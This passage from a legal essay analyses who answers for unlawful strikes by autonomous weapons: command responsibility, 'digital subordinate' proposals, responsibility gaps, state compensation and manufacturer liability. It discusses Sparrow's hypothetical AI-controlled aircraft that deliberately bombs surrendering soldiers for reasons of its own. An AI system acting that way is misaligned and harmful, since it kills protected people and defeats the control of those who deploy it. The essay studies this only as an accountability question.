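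Scharf and Bazzy instead want judges to adapt the rules on accomplices by treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators". People would be responsible if they knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely. Their article is about software that recommends targets, such as the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel, but a court could apply the same idea to an autonomous weapon. The label is unhelpful, because a munition has no intentions that a person could share. The test is also too broad, because even letting a weapon search for two hours instead of one makes an unlawful strike more likely. If a court limited the test to serious and unjustified risks, it would be much the same as recklessness.

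Punishing negligence would go further and cover the mistyped coordinate. Its supporters can point out that the mistake kills twelve passengers, as the deliberate attack does, and that a simple check would have saved them. But a war crimes conviction carries a stigma that a tired handler who swapped two digits may not deserve. Negligence is also hard to judge fairly when the interface was confusing or the force had taught the handler to trust the machine. Bo's 2025 article describes research on aviation accidents in which investigators kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A crime of negligence could put the blame on handlers in the same way, because a mistyped number is easier to prove than a decision to save money on training.

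*Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021) raises a similar objection to prosecuting developers for anything short of intentional wrongdoing. Developers are far from the battlefield, and most unlawful strikes will result from a combination of design choices, human errors and circumstances, so Boutin thinks punishing a programmer would usually be scapegoating. This argument is persuasive for an ordinary coding error, but not for an engineer who knows that the munition misidentifies buses as tanks and removes that result from the test report.

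## When a commander answers for handlers and their weapons

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Unlike the wider duties of responsible command, it requires a crime, so a subordinate must normally have had a guilty state of mind. After a mistaken strike by an autonomous weapon, there may be no such subordinate. The doctrine otherwise looks well suited to these weapons, since a prosecutor does not have to prove that the superior meant to harm civilians.

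### The elements

In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Yamashita to death over his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. It held him liable for failing to prevent them, not only for what he had ordered. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine of command responsibility to this trial.

Article 86 of Additional Protocol I made this a treaty rule. A subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew of it, or had information that should have led them to conclude it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies the version in Article 28 of the Rome Statute. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, finds the same three elements in every definition: a superior–subordinate relationship, actual or constructive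 knowledge of the crimes, and a failure to take the necessary and reasonable measures.

The relationship between commander and subordinate depends on effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the subordinate's crimes. Judges ask whether the person could issue orders and have them obeyed, discipline or remove people, and send units into action or withdraw them. A brigade commander has this control over the brigade's own handlers, but probably not over an allied radar crew or the manufacturer's engineers.

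The *Čelebići* case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, clarified the second element. In 2001 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) held that a superior has "reason to know" only if available information gave notice of subordinates' offences. General information may be enough, such as a warning that certain soldiers are violent or were drinking before a mission. Article 28 uses "should have known", which ICC judges have read as a duty to find out. That makes negligence sufficient for a military commander. A civilian superior must have known or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated crimes, so a ministry official with authority over handlers is harder to convict than an officer.

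The ICC's appeal judges considered the third element in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. They acquitted him in 2018, by three to two, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties of commanding troops in another country. A commander must take the measures that are necessary and reasonable in the circumstances, but not every conceivable measure.

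In the *Hadžihasanović* decision of 2003, a majority of the ICTY's appeal judges held that commanders are not liable for failing to punish crimes committed before they took over. An officer who takes over a battery and finds evidence in its logs of a deliberate attack on civilians before then would therefore escape this form of liability, though not necessarily military discipline. Article 28 also requires the crimes to be "a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control, and ICC judges have disagreed about how close that link must be.

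### When no subordinate has committed a crime

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that command responsibility requires an underlying crime because without one the superior had nothing to prevent. Spadaro concludes that the subordinate must have committed the crime, or been about to commit it, with all its elements present, including the mental one. If the weapon's autonomy keeps its handler from forming the required intent, the handler's superior is not liable either.

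This matters a great deal in the hypothetical bus strike, in which a munition kills twelve passengers. The brigade commander did not order the launch but had the power to stop it.

| What happened | Crime by a subordinate? | Brigade commander liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical commander and handler aimed at buses | Yes | Yes, if the brigade commander knew or should have known, and failed to act |
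| Tactical commander ignored a known high error rate | Probably under Protocol I, probably not at the ICC | Possibly under Protocol I, probably not at the ICC |
| Handler mistyped a coordinate | No | No |
| Unforeseeable fault | No | No |

Suppose the brigade commander in the third case had cancelled the handlers' training to save time. If a handler had then deliberately attacked a bus, that neglect could have helped to convict the brigade commander. But the handler made an honest mistake, so the neglect cannot help to convict, even though the passengers still died and missing training is more likely to contribute to a mistake than to a deliberate attack.

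Under Article 28, a superior can be convicted for negligence, but only if a subordinate committed a crime, and the subordinate's negligence is not enough to establish one. A force that never tells its handlers how often the munition misidentifies buses therefore protects their superiors from command responsibility, as well as protecting the handlers themselves. A superior who knows the error rate and uses an uninformed handler to attack civilians can still be directly liable.

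Keeping handlers inside the chain of command gives the commander human subordinates to train, restrain and punish. Anyebe's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Command Responsibility Under International Humanitarian Law* therefore bases the commander's liability on the human subordinate who deploys the weapon unlawfully. A prosecutor also need not identify the guilty handler by name. If three shifts shared a console and one of them moved the search area onto a refugee camp, it may be enough to prove that someone under the commander did so with the required intent. A commander who learns of the crime only afterwards must still punish or report it, but an honest error does not become a crime because the handler was in the chain of command.

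Spadaro argues that a first malfunction puts the handler and superior on notice, and that the superior may then have to ground the system until it is fixed. Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, similarly reasons that an unintended action is truly unforeseeable only the first time it happens.

However, a crew can foresee a strike without intending it. If the first incident shows that the munition attacks one bus in five, a crew that launches it again over a road with one bus on it knowingly takes a 20% risk of attacking that bus. That may be reckless enough for a crime under Protocol I, but probably not at the ICC. The superior might therefore avoid liability at the ICC even after the warning, because no subordinate would be guilty of a crime there.

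Miller, a US Army lawyer, also argues that a commander who keeps using a malfunctioning weapon without investigating could be criminally liable. This is persuasive as a standard for military discipline, but under Article 28 a prosecutor would still need to identify a crime committed by a subordinate.

### Proposals to make the weapon a subordinate

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) tries to remove the obstacle by counting the weapon itself as the subordinate. Its main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and could not communicate with its sender once inside the site's isolated network. The paper does not discuss loitering munitions, but most of its reasoning would apply to them.

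One argument starts with the soldier, who counts as a subordinate despite making independent decisions because those decisions fall within an organised system of command and control. An autonomous weapon also operates within such a system. A commander can give it instructions, restrict it to certain targets, supervise it, replace it and withdraw it. Whether this amounts to effective control depends on the weapon's design. Real-time monitoring and a working abort command would suggest that it does. Control is doubtful if the weapon is out of contact, and absent if it pursues a goal entirely outside its instructions.

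They must also identify an underlying crime. They suggest that a sophisticated weapon might meet the mental element, since it can register a circumstance and calculate the consequences of acting. But they prefer to argue that the wrongful act is enough without a guilty mind. They point out that a commander can be liable for failing to stop a mentally ill soldier from killing civilians, even if a court could not convict the soldier. They also regard command responsibility as punishment for the superior's own neglect of duty, so the subordinate's guilt matters less.

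For the remaining duty, the duty to punish, Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the word "repress" in Article 28, which the *Bemba* trial judges took to include subduing and restraining. A commander can repress a faulty weapon by having its software corrected or withdrawing it from service. On this theory, a brigade commander who had ignored reports of the munition's defect could be guilty of the bus strike even though every handler was innocent.

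Scharf and Bazzy use the term "digital subordinates" and would extend the category of commander to developers, procurement officers and operators. Buchan and Tsagourias would exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon for military use, because influence over a weapon is not effective control. They would include a programmer outside the chain of command only in exceptional cases of joint control. The narrower category is more defensible, because a procurement officer who signed the contract years earlier cannot stop a launch.

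Miller instead uses the doctrine as a design standard, without calling the weapon a subordinate. Under this standard, states should build an autonomous weapon so that commanders can understand its capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected. In Miller's example, a commander could confine an anti-tank weapon to stretches of road far from towns and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out, but the weapon would need direct supervision in a town if it could not distinguish tanks from cars there. These conditions allow a commander to prevent unlawful strikes, but they do not create criminal liability where there was none.

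Other lawyers would adapt the doctrine or go further than it does. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that the doctrine will have to change because it holds commanders liable for violations they could foresee. Spadaro also describes a proposal by James Kraska for a broader "command accountability", which includes administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. Armed forces already use non-judicial measures after serious failures and can apply them to a commander whose handlers were innocent, but doing so does not find the commander guilty of a war crime.

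### Whether a machine can be a criminal's substitute

In one study that Spadaro cites, military and civilian staff at the Dutch defence ministry tended to attribute more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone flown by a person. That may help explain why the idea of a digital subordinate appeals to people, but it doesn't determine the weapon's legal status. Commanders withdraw, replace and restrict all their weapons, and nobody concludes from this that a howitzer is under their command in the way a gunner is. The CCW expert group also warns, in its guiding principles, against treating autonomous weapons as if they were human.

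The lack of a crime is the most serious difficulty for Buchan and Tsagourias. Even if software can have something like knowledge, a munition that mistakes a bus for a tank no more "knows" that it is attacking civilians than a soldier who makes the same mistake. It would "know" that it was attacking a bus only if someone had set it to recognise and strike buses, and that person may well be guilty already.

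Dropping the mental element would make the crime of attacking civilians hard to identify. Civilian deaths are not always unlawful, and the crime is defined by what the attacker directs the attack against, which investigators often cannot determine from the wreckage alone. A commander might also become liable for the honest mistakes of human soldiers, a liability that existing law excludes.

The example of the mentally ill soldier also provides little support. Such a soldier may fully intend to kill civilians and escape conviction only because illness removes the blame. Spadaro adds that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind.

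Punishment is a further obstacle, because effective control means an ability to prevent or punish, and commanders cannot discipline a munition or send it to a prosecutor. Spadaro therefore concludes that there is no superior–subordinate relationship. This may go slightly too far, because a commander who grounds a faulty munition has done the most urgent thing that the duty to repress requires. But grounding does not replace punishment, which is partly meant to deter others. A soldier who sees a comrade court-martialled may be less likely to fire on civilians, whereas punishing one munition would not affect the next, whose behaviour depends on its software and sensors.

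Spadaro compares punishing an autonomous weapon with convicting a company of a crime, which some countries allow although a company has no mind. A fine or the loss of a licence affects managers and owners, who can change how the company behaves. Deactivating a munition deprives the armed forces of a piece of equipment but punishes nobody. The Future of Life Institute also doubts that punishing a machine would satisfy people's sense of justice.

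Supporters can reply that they want to hold liable a commander who ignored clear warnings, and that calling the weapon a subordinate is only a means to that end. This is the best argument for the proposal, but it suggests that the proposal is unnecessarily complicated. If the commander's neglect is the wrong, legislators can make that neglect an offence without pretending that the weapon committed one. They would then have to decide openly how careless a commander must be to be liable. Spadaro fears that changing the doctrine itself would make whoever was nominally in control liable whenever something went wrong.

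### Soldiers, ordinary weapons and dogs

Part of the disagreement is about which subject of existing law an autonomous weapon most resembles. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, doubts that any of the usual comparisons is a sound basis for the law people want to derive from it.

A weapon resembles a soldier in that both act out of the commander's sight, but a munition follows only the limits that people have given it. An instructor can teach a recruit a general rule and expect the recruit to apply it to something new, because military training relies on the recruit's common sense and basic moral understanding. Crootof argues that it would be unjust to convict commanders for a weapon's actions when they can neither predict nor punish those actions.

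Comparing an autonomous weapon with an ordinary one keeps responsibility with people, which is correct for criminal law, but it can make the commander's task seem simpler than it is. A gunner's superior can assume that tomorrow's shells will behave like today's, but Crootof points out that a weapon able to learn in the field may eventually differ from the one that reviewers approved. More time and distance also separate the decision to use such a weapon from the harm. If an autonomous weapon unexpectedly destroys a hospital, the law of ordinary weapons treats the event as an accident, and the victims bear the loss.

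Trained animals fall somewhere between weapons and combatants. They act independently, and training changes their behaviour. An article on the legal website Just Security suggests that they may be the best analogy for autonomous weapons, and gives the example of dogs that the Soviet army trained to carry explosives under German tanks in the Second World War. By some accounts, the army had trained them with its own tanks, so in battle some ran towards Soviet vehicles instead. An autonomous weapon can fail in much the same way if its target profile was developed from the wrong examples.

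*The Robot Dogs of War* also defends the comparison with military working dogs, but does so to make the ethical argument that some common objections to autonomous weapons are overstated. The legal lesson comes from how armed forces treat the dogs' handlers. In 2006 American courts martial convicted two army dog handlers over the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The Army had earlier reprimanded and fined a colonel there for dereliction of duty, partly because he had allowed dogs at interrogations without his superiors' approval. The handlers answered for what they did with the dogs and the colonel for his own failures, so nobody needed to decide whether the dogs were his subordinates.

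The dog comparison therefore supports the ordinary reading of command responsibility, in which the subordinate is the handler. It is less helpful in judging what the handler should have known. A dog handler may work with one animal for years and can see when it is agitated, but a munition's handler may never have used that particular one before, and hundreds of others can have the same defect. Crootof concludes that states need supplementary rules because no existing category fits closely enough.

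### What test results and error reports tell a commander

A brigade commander will seldom be able to inspect a munition's code. The commander will instead receive a summary of test results, error reports from other units, and notices of software updates. Lawyers have to decide when these documents give a commander reason to know that something is wrong.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that commanders cannot plead a lack of technical expertise and must scrutinise what the weapon reports instead of accepting it. A misidentification during an exercise, a technical report of defective software, or press coverage of erratic behaviour could put them on notice. So could an available upgrade that would distinguish civilian from military targets more accurately, if the commander failed to install it. Commanders who authorise automatic updates must exclude any that might make the weapon less able to comply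 with IHL. Miller adds that commanders may not rely unreasonably on assurances from above or below. The best reason for these requirements is that a more lenient rule would reward officers for not reading reports.

The opposing case rests on how armed forces divide their work. Bo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect everyone involved to know everything, because each person has to rely on others' earlier decisions. A brigade commander may have thousands of soldiers and dozens of weapon types, each with its own reported defects. After a disaster, investigators can easily pick out the one message that mattered from hundreds that did not. Buchan and Tsagourias themselves accept that commanders need not test every line of code or predict every action, and that a commander who makes a reasonable assessment is not to blame if it proves wrong. They also recognise that a weapon may send back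 more data than anyone can interpret, or act too quickly for its report to be useful.

Both sides can accept that a reviewer's conditions matter once they are in the weapon's manual. According to Bo and colleagues, experts have argued that departing from those conditions could be evidence of the user's intent or knowledge. A commander who followed the manual would have a much better defence.

Error reports are harder to assess because each one may be bad luck. Suppose the supplier sends an update, and engineers think there is a 10% chance that it has raised the munition's error rate for tractors from 0.5% to 5%. The munitions then meet 20 tractors and strike one by mistake. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly one strike is about 9% with the good update and 38% with the bad one. The chance that the update is bad is now:

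(0.10 × 0.38) / (0.10 × 0.38 + 0.90 × 0.09) ≈ 32%

With two strikes among the 20 tractors, the same calculation would give about 83%. These figures are invented, but they show why a commander cannot wait for proof. The first report justifies asking questions and restricting the munition's use. After the second, it would be very hard to argue that a commander who continued as before was being careful.

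But such reports give notice of a faulty weapon, while the *Čelebići* test concerns offences by subordinates. An 83% chance that the update is bad does not mean that a handler is about to commit a crime. The reports matter to command responsibility mainly if the handlers or the tactical commander have also seen them and launch anyway, with the state of mind that the crime requires.

Other records give more information about people's conduct. If the log shows that one crew has repeatedly dismissed warnings about an exclusion zone, or moved its search area towards a village without an order, the commander may have reason to suspect a crime without knowing anything about the software. An alert that sends such entries to brigade headquarters would probably do more to put a commander on notice than a long technical report.

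Which measures are reasonable depends on the commander's powers. A battalion commander cannot rewrite the software, but can stop launches, confine the munition to open country, ask for the missing test data, report the fault to someone who can fix it, and sometimes refuse an update. The strict view is that a commander can nearly always ground the munition. The lenient view is that grounding it may leave troops unprotected against an attack, so a smaller search area or a second check might be reasonable instead. The strict view is stronger when the commander has guided munitions to use instead, and the lenient view is stronger when missiles are incoming and there is no alternative.

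Forwarding an error report would not be enough if the commander could also suspend launches while waiting for an answer. Investigators may be unable to tell the commander why the software acted as it did. Miller thinks the commander would then probably have to either severely limit the weapon's use or stop using it.

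## Who answers when no one in the chain is criminally liable

If a munition kills twelve bus passengers because a handler swapped two digits or a processor developed a hidden fault, probably nobody in the chain of command has committed a war crime. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap, in which a weapon does serious unlawful harm but no person can justly be held responsible. Some conclude that states should give up the weapons. Others would accept the gap in criminal law and make the state or the manufacturer pay.

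### The argument for a responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no targeting error, and it has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

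1. A war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it. To kill people without anyone answering for it is to treat them like vermin.
2. The programmers cannot justly answer if they warned the buyer of the weapon's limits, or if the weapon makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer cannot justly answer if the weapon really chose its own target, because the order to launch did not determine that choice.
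4. The machine cannot answer, because people cannot punish something that is unable to suffer.
5. Using such a weapon in war is therefore wrong.

Sparrow applies this only to weapons far more independent than today's. An officer who uses an existing autonomous weapon is like one who orders long-range artillery fire, and remains responsible if the weapon kills the wrong people. The brigade's munitions are like artillery because they only compare sensor readings with a profile. Sparrow compares future weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that adults do not control them, but understand too little to deserve punishment.

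Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes a legal version of the argument, starting from states' existing duties to prosecute war crimes and give victims a remedy. A court could convict someone who deliberately misused the weapon, but other operators and programmers would usually lack intent, and command responsibility requires a subordinate's crime. In civil courts, immunities and high costs would defeat most claims. Human Rights Watch adds that a soldier who commits a crime no commander could foresee is still guilty, whereas nobody is guilty when a machine does the same thing, and the machine could repeat the act until a commander had some warning. The organisation concludes that states should ban the weapons. It includes weapons whose human supervision is too limited to matter, so its argument covers more weapons than Sparrow's.

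### Replies to the argument

The most common reply is that the commanding officer can justly be held responsible. Whoever launches a weapon knowing that it may behave unpredictably is responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow objects that this punishes officers for something they did not control. The objection holds against a charge of killing the surrendering soldiers, but the officer did control the decision to use an unpredictable weapon near people who might surrender. The reply works well when the launch was careless, but poorly when the officer had good reason to trust the weapon.

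Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility for such cases, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Consent removes much of the unfairness of holding that person responsible, and a minister who had given it might have to resign after an atrocity. But no criminal court could convict someone just for having made that promise, and a general who has to sign to keep a post has hardly consented freely.

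Another reply is that someone need not always be able to answer for the deaths, because war has always included blameless accidents. Heller gives the example of bombs that an unexpected wind carries into a town. Sparrow accepts this, but objects to weapons whose nature makes it "typically" impossible to identify anyone responsible. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often blameless deaths would occur, which nobody has the figures to settle.

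*Just War and Robots’ Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) asks whether autonomous weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, and denies that responsibility is the crucial moral question. On that view, a weapon that killed half as many civilians as artillery might be permissible even if nobody could answer for the deaths it caused. Most civilians would presumably prefer the safer weapon. But Sparrow thinks bereaved relatives deserve to know who was responsible and why, and they still would not know.

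*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that Sparrow's description of the machine is incoherent, because a weapon cannot make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Child soldiers seem to do just that, but a munition that matches a shape to a stored profile is nothing like a child making a decision, so the objection holds for today's weapons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead challenges Sparrow's claim that nobody could punish the machine. No existing weapon comes close to meeting Sparrow's test for punishment, which requires that the machine suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if they punished it by mistake.

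Sparrow also considers each candidate for responsibility separately and rejects each one, which overlooks the possibility that several people share responsibility. Civil courts have rules for shared responsibility. Suppose a court values the bus families' losses at $3 million and attributes half to the supplier's poor testing and half to the state, but the supplier is bankrupt. If each defendant owed only its own share, the families would get $1.5 million. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the full amount from the state, which would then have to recover what it could from the supplier. Rethinking SLIC notes that courts have not tested such rules where one contributor is a robot, which can never be liable. Courts could avoid this problem by dividing the loss only among the people and organisations involved.

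IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that criminal law also has old doctrines for people who direct the acts of others. These help when someone has a guilty mind. Financial liability is easier to share than criminal guilt, because a court can divide damages among several careless people but cannot combine their carelessness to convict any of them of a war crime.

### The moral crumple zone

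Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries about the opposite mistake, blaming someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system rather than the operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and made it worse by shutting off the emergency pumps. But their control room gave no direct reading of the water level, managers had left a clogging problem unsolved for weeks, and the plant had skimped on valve tests to save money. Newspapers mainly blamed human error. A presidential commission identified systemic problems but still wrote that without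 "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a video on a phone, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, so no criminal court examined the company's choice to rely on one person staying alert while the car drove itself.

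The same strike can create both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone. In the case of the mistyped coordinate, no court could convict the handler of a war crime, but the army might still dismiss them. The officer who cut the training and the company that designed a confusing entry screen might face no consequences.

A formal place in the hierarchy gives the handler some protection from blame. A signed order shows who chose the search area, and commanders have their own duties to train and supervise, so a handler can point to a superior's failure. But the hierarchy also gives the handler a duty to watch the weapon. A log can prove that the handler neglected this duty, even if the force made some neglect almost certain by assigning twenty munitions to one person. The officers who judge the case usually outrank the handler, and they have no disciplinary power over the designers. Bo and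 colleagues observe that it is still unclear what a responsible chain of command for autonomous weapons looks like. This leaves senior officers room to decide afterwards what the handler should have done.

After the Kunduz and World Central Kitchen strikes, the armed forces responsible disciplined some senior officers, so blame does not always fall only on the lowest ranks. But these cases are a limited guide to autonomous weapons, because people chose the targets in both and there was no weapon designer whose choices the inquiry might have overlooked. A place in the hierarchy probably helps a handler only if the handler's duties match their powers. A force could specify how many munitions one person may watch and what the display must show, and make a named officer answer for meeting those conditions. After a strike, investigators would then have to ask that officer about the twenty munitions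 before they blamed the handler.

### What the state owes

Under international law, a state answers for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers disobey orders. A claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breached one of its obligations, but need not prove that any individual is guilty. Attribution is the easier part. *War Torts* argues that a state answers for what an autonomous weapon it fields does, whether one likens the weapon to a rifle or to a soldier. A state in breach owes full reparation, which may mean restoring what it destroyed, paying compensation, or acknowledging the wrong.

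Proving a breach is harder, because much of the law on attacks requires only reasonable care, not a particular result. The mistyped coordinate and the skipped check would probably breach the duty to take precautions, so the state would owe the bus families compensation even though nobody committed a crime. The unforeseeable fault would probably not breach any duty, so the state would owe them nothing. State responsibility therefore covers much of the carelessness that war crimes law leaves out, but not true accidents.

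Bo and colleagues add that governments still disagree about what IHL requires of the people who use these weapons, which makes a breach harder to establish. If several people contributed to a breach, it may also be hard to show when and where it occurred, or how one person's lapse relates to another's. The state usually holds the records that would settle these questions.

Claimants also need a forum that can hear their claim. Reisman (2013) points out in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* that under human rights and investment law, the injured party can bring the claim and receive the compensation. Under the law of war, governments normally bring claims against each other, so victims depend on their own state to take up the case. The International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have consented. In 2016, 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the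 court's compulsory jurisdiction, and the United States, Russia, China and France were not among them.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, then settled in 1996 and paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting fault. American courts had rejected claims against the government and the manufacturer of the ship's air-defence weapon, because American law bars claims arising from combat. It also bars claims against the government that arise abroad or that challenge policy decisions, and the choice of weapon is probably such a decision.

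Most victims can hope only for a voluntary payment. *War Torts* cites about $32 million in American payments to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. After Kunduz, the United States offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, while its settlement with Iran came to more than $200,000 for each death. The Kunduz families' losses were no smaller, but no government was pressing their claims in an international court.

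The United States also has a statutory claims system for damage its forces cause abroad, but it excludes combat damage. Smart, in *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability*, examines that exclusion and argues for compensating all civilian victims whether or not anyone was negligent, especially when a powerful state attacks a much weaker one that did not start the conflict. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues against the wider immunity of states on the grounds that it rests on policy and legal theory does not require it.

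Ukrainians have another route to compensation. Since 2023 a register set up through the Council of Europe has recorded damage from Russia's invasion, and in December 2025 states signed a convention to create a commission to decide claims. The families of those killed by the drone in Zaporizhzhia could therefore have their losses recorded without suing in Russia. Paying them would still require money from Russia or its frozen assets.

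### Making states pay for more

Four groups of proposals would change who pays or what victims have to prove.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Adopted by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War torts, 2016 version | The state that used the autonomous weapon | A serious violation of IHL that caused the harm; no need to prove carelessness | No |
| War torts, 2022 version | The state that caused the harm, with any weapon | Civilian harm from an act in armed conflict, lawful or not | No |
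| Imputed accountability | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| No-fault compensation | The state, in most versions | Harm from its military operations | Not as a general duty to civilians; the United States has a scheme for contractors |
| Manufacturer liability | The company | Usually a defect or negligence, and a way around any immunity | Partly, through existing national law |

Crootof takes the idea of war torts from tort law, which makes people pay for certain injuries they cause. In the 2016 article, Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of IHL for which a state has to pay, whether or not the act is also a war crime. For autonomous weapons, Crootof proposes strict liability, meaning that the state pays even if everyone took reasonable care. One reason is that tracing an injury through complex software to one person's carelessness would be nearly impossible. Another is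 that courts already apply strict liability to lawful but unusually dangerous activities.

Strict liability also gives a state a reason to use the weapon less. Under a negligence rule, a force that takes reasonable care pays nothing, however many missions it flies. The brigade's mission, with 30 civilian vehicles and an error rate of 0.5%, has an expected 0.15 mistaken strikes. If each mistaken strike cost the state $2 million, the expected cost of a launch would be $300,000. Halving both the search area and the duration would cut it to $75,000. If the state instead paid $6,000 for each of two people in the car, the expected costs would be $1,800 and $450, which are unlikely to change anyone's plans. Even the larger sums would affect the brigade only if the defence ministry charged them to its budget or limited its missions.

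The 2016 version still requires a violation of IHL, but there may not be one if everyone took care. Strict liability would therefore go beyond the existing law of state responsibility. It would also make states pay for blameless mistakes involving autonomous weapons but not artillery, which might encourage them to use artillery even where it would kill more civilians. Crootof's 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, avoids both problems by making states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict.

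In *Avoid or compensate?*, Ronen expects liability without fault to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. For instance, a defender might hide guns among houses to increase what the attacker must pay, and a rich attacker might come to treat payment as permission to cause harm. Both would be unlawful, but a compensation scheme would still have to avoid rewarding them.

Crootof (2016) suggests a special tribunal, with independent officials who could sue on victims' behalf, as well as claims in national courts. Crootof argues that states might agree because they object more to admitting guilt than to paying, and cites the United States' settlement with Iran. That settlement is weak evidence for a permanent scheme, since the United States knew in advance how much it would pay and never accepted the court's jurisdiction over Iran's case.

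In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed makes the broader proposal that international governance needs a mechanism for "imputed accountability", which would attribute a violation to a person or institution that is liable for it but may not have committed it. Reed argues that existing forms of accountability are insufficient because individual agents may not have controlled the outcome, investigation and weapons review are unreliable, and governments have failed to agree on rules.

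Reed does not specify to whom the failure would be imputed, what a claimant would have to prove, or which body would decide, and concedes that a credible mechanism would be hard to achieve. Those details matter because imputing a failure to someone who did not cause it is very close to the moral crumple zone Elish warns about. Imputing it to the handler would create such a zone by law. It would be fairer to impute it to the defence ministry, which chose the weapon and can afford to pay, but the result would then closely resemble a war tort.

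### Compensation without fault

Under a no-fault scheme, victims have to prove only that the activity it covers harmed them. Some countries compensate people injured by vaccines this way. Human Rights Watch considered a similar scheme for autonomous weapons but rejected it as an answer to the accountability gap, because victims would be paid without anyone being condemned or any recognition that the victims had been wronged. It also doubted that many governments would agree to such a scheme.

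Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, propose such a scheme for all civilians harmed by a state's military operations. They model it on an American programme dating from the Second World War, under which employers or the government compensate civilian contractors for injury or death from war hazards. They argue that paying other civilians too would give them some support and make the true costs of war visible.

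Human Rights Watch is right that compensation is not punishment, but a state can compensate victims and still punish offenders. Paying the bus families within months would not prevent prosecutors from investigating the commander. The scheme would also cover the unforeseeable fault, for which the families could otherwise expect nothing. They would still have to show whose munition hit the bus, which may be difficult if both sides use similar weapons and the wreckage lies behind enemy lines.

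### Manufacturers

In 2015 Human Rights Watch described American weapons manufacturers as almost completely immune from civil claims. The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects a company if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the company did not hide dangers it knew about. By 2015 lower courts had also extended the government's immunity for combat activities to contractors.

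The Supreme Court narrowed that protection on 22 April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor … Are Not Preempted* (2026), an American soldier sued a contractor, alleging that it had negligently supervised a worker who carried out a suicide bombing at a base in Afghanistan. The Court held, six to three, that a contractor shares the government's protection only when its conduct amounts to the government's own. A contractor that fails to follow military instructions does not meet that test. The dissenters warned that such lawsuits would interfere with the conduct of war. Congress could reverse the ruling by statute.

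The decision's reasoning could matter for the brigade's munition, although the case was not about weapon design. A supplier that built the target profile exactly as the Pentagon specified would probably remain protected. A supplier that skipped tests or sent out an update without approval, when its contract required both, would have a much weaker defence. The bus families would still need lawyers and experts they could afford, and an American court willing to hear a case about deaths abroad.

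They would also have to prove that the product was defective or the company careless. If a car's brakes fail, a court may infer a defect, because sound brakes do not normally fail. Human Rights Watch points out that civilian deaths do not support the same inference, because IHL permits some incidental deaths and a weapon may cause them while working as designed. The organization also found that American courts had been reluctant to treat faulty software as a manufacturing defect. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. No court has yet decided whether the directive helps someone injured by a weapon abroad.

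Proving that the supplier broke its contract may be simpler than proving that the software was defective. If the contract required the supplier to announce every update, and a log recorded which version was on the munition, the families would have a specific breach to prove. But they could use that evidence only if the armed forces released it or a court ordered them to.
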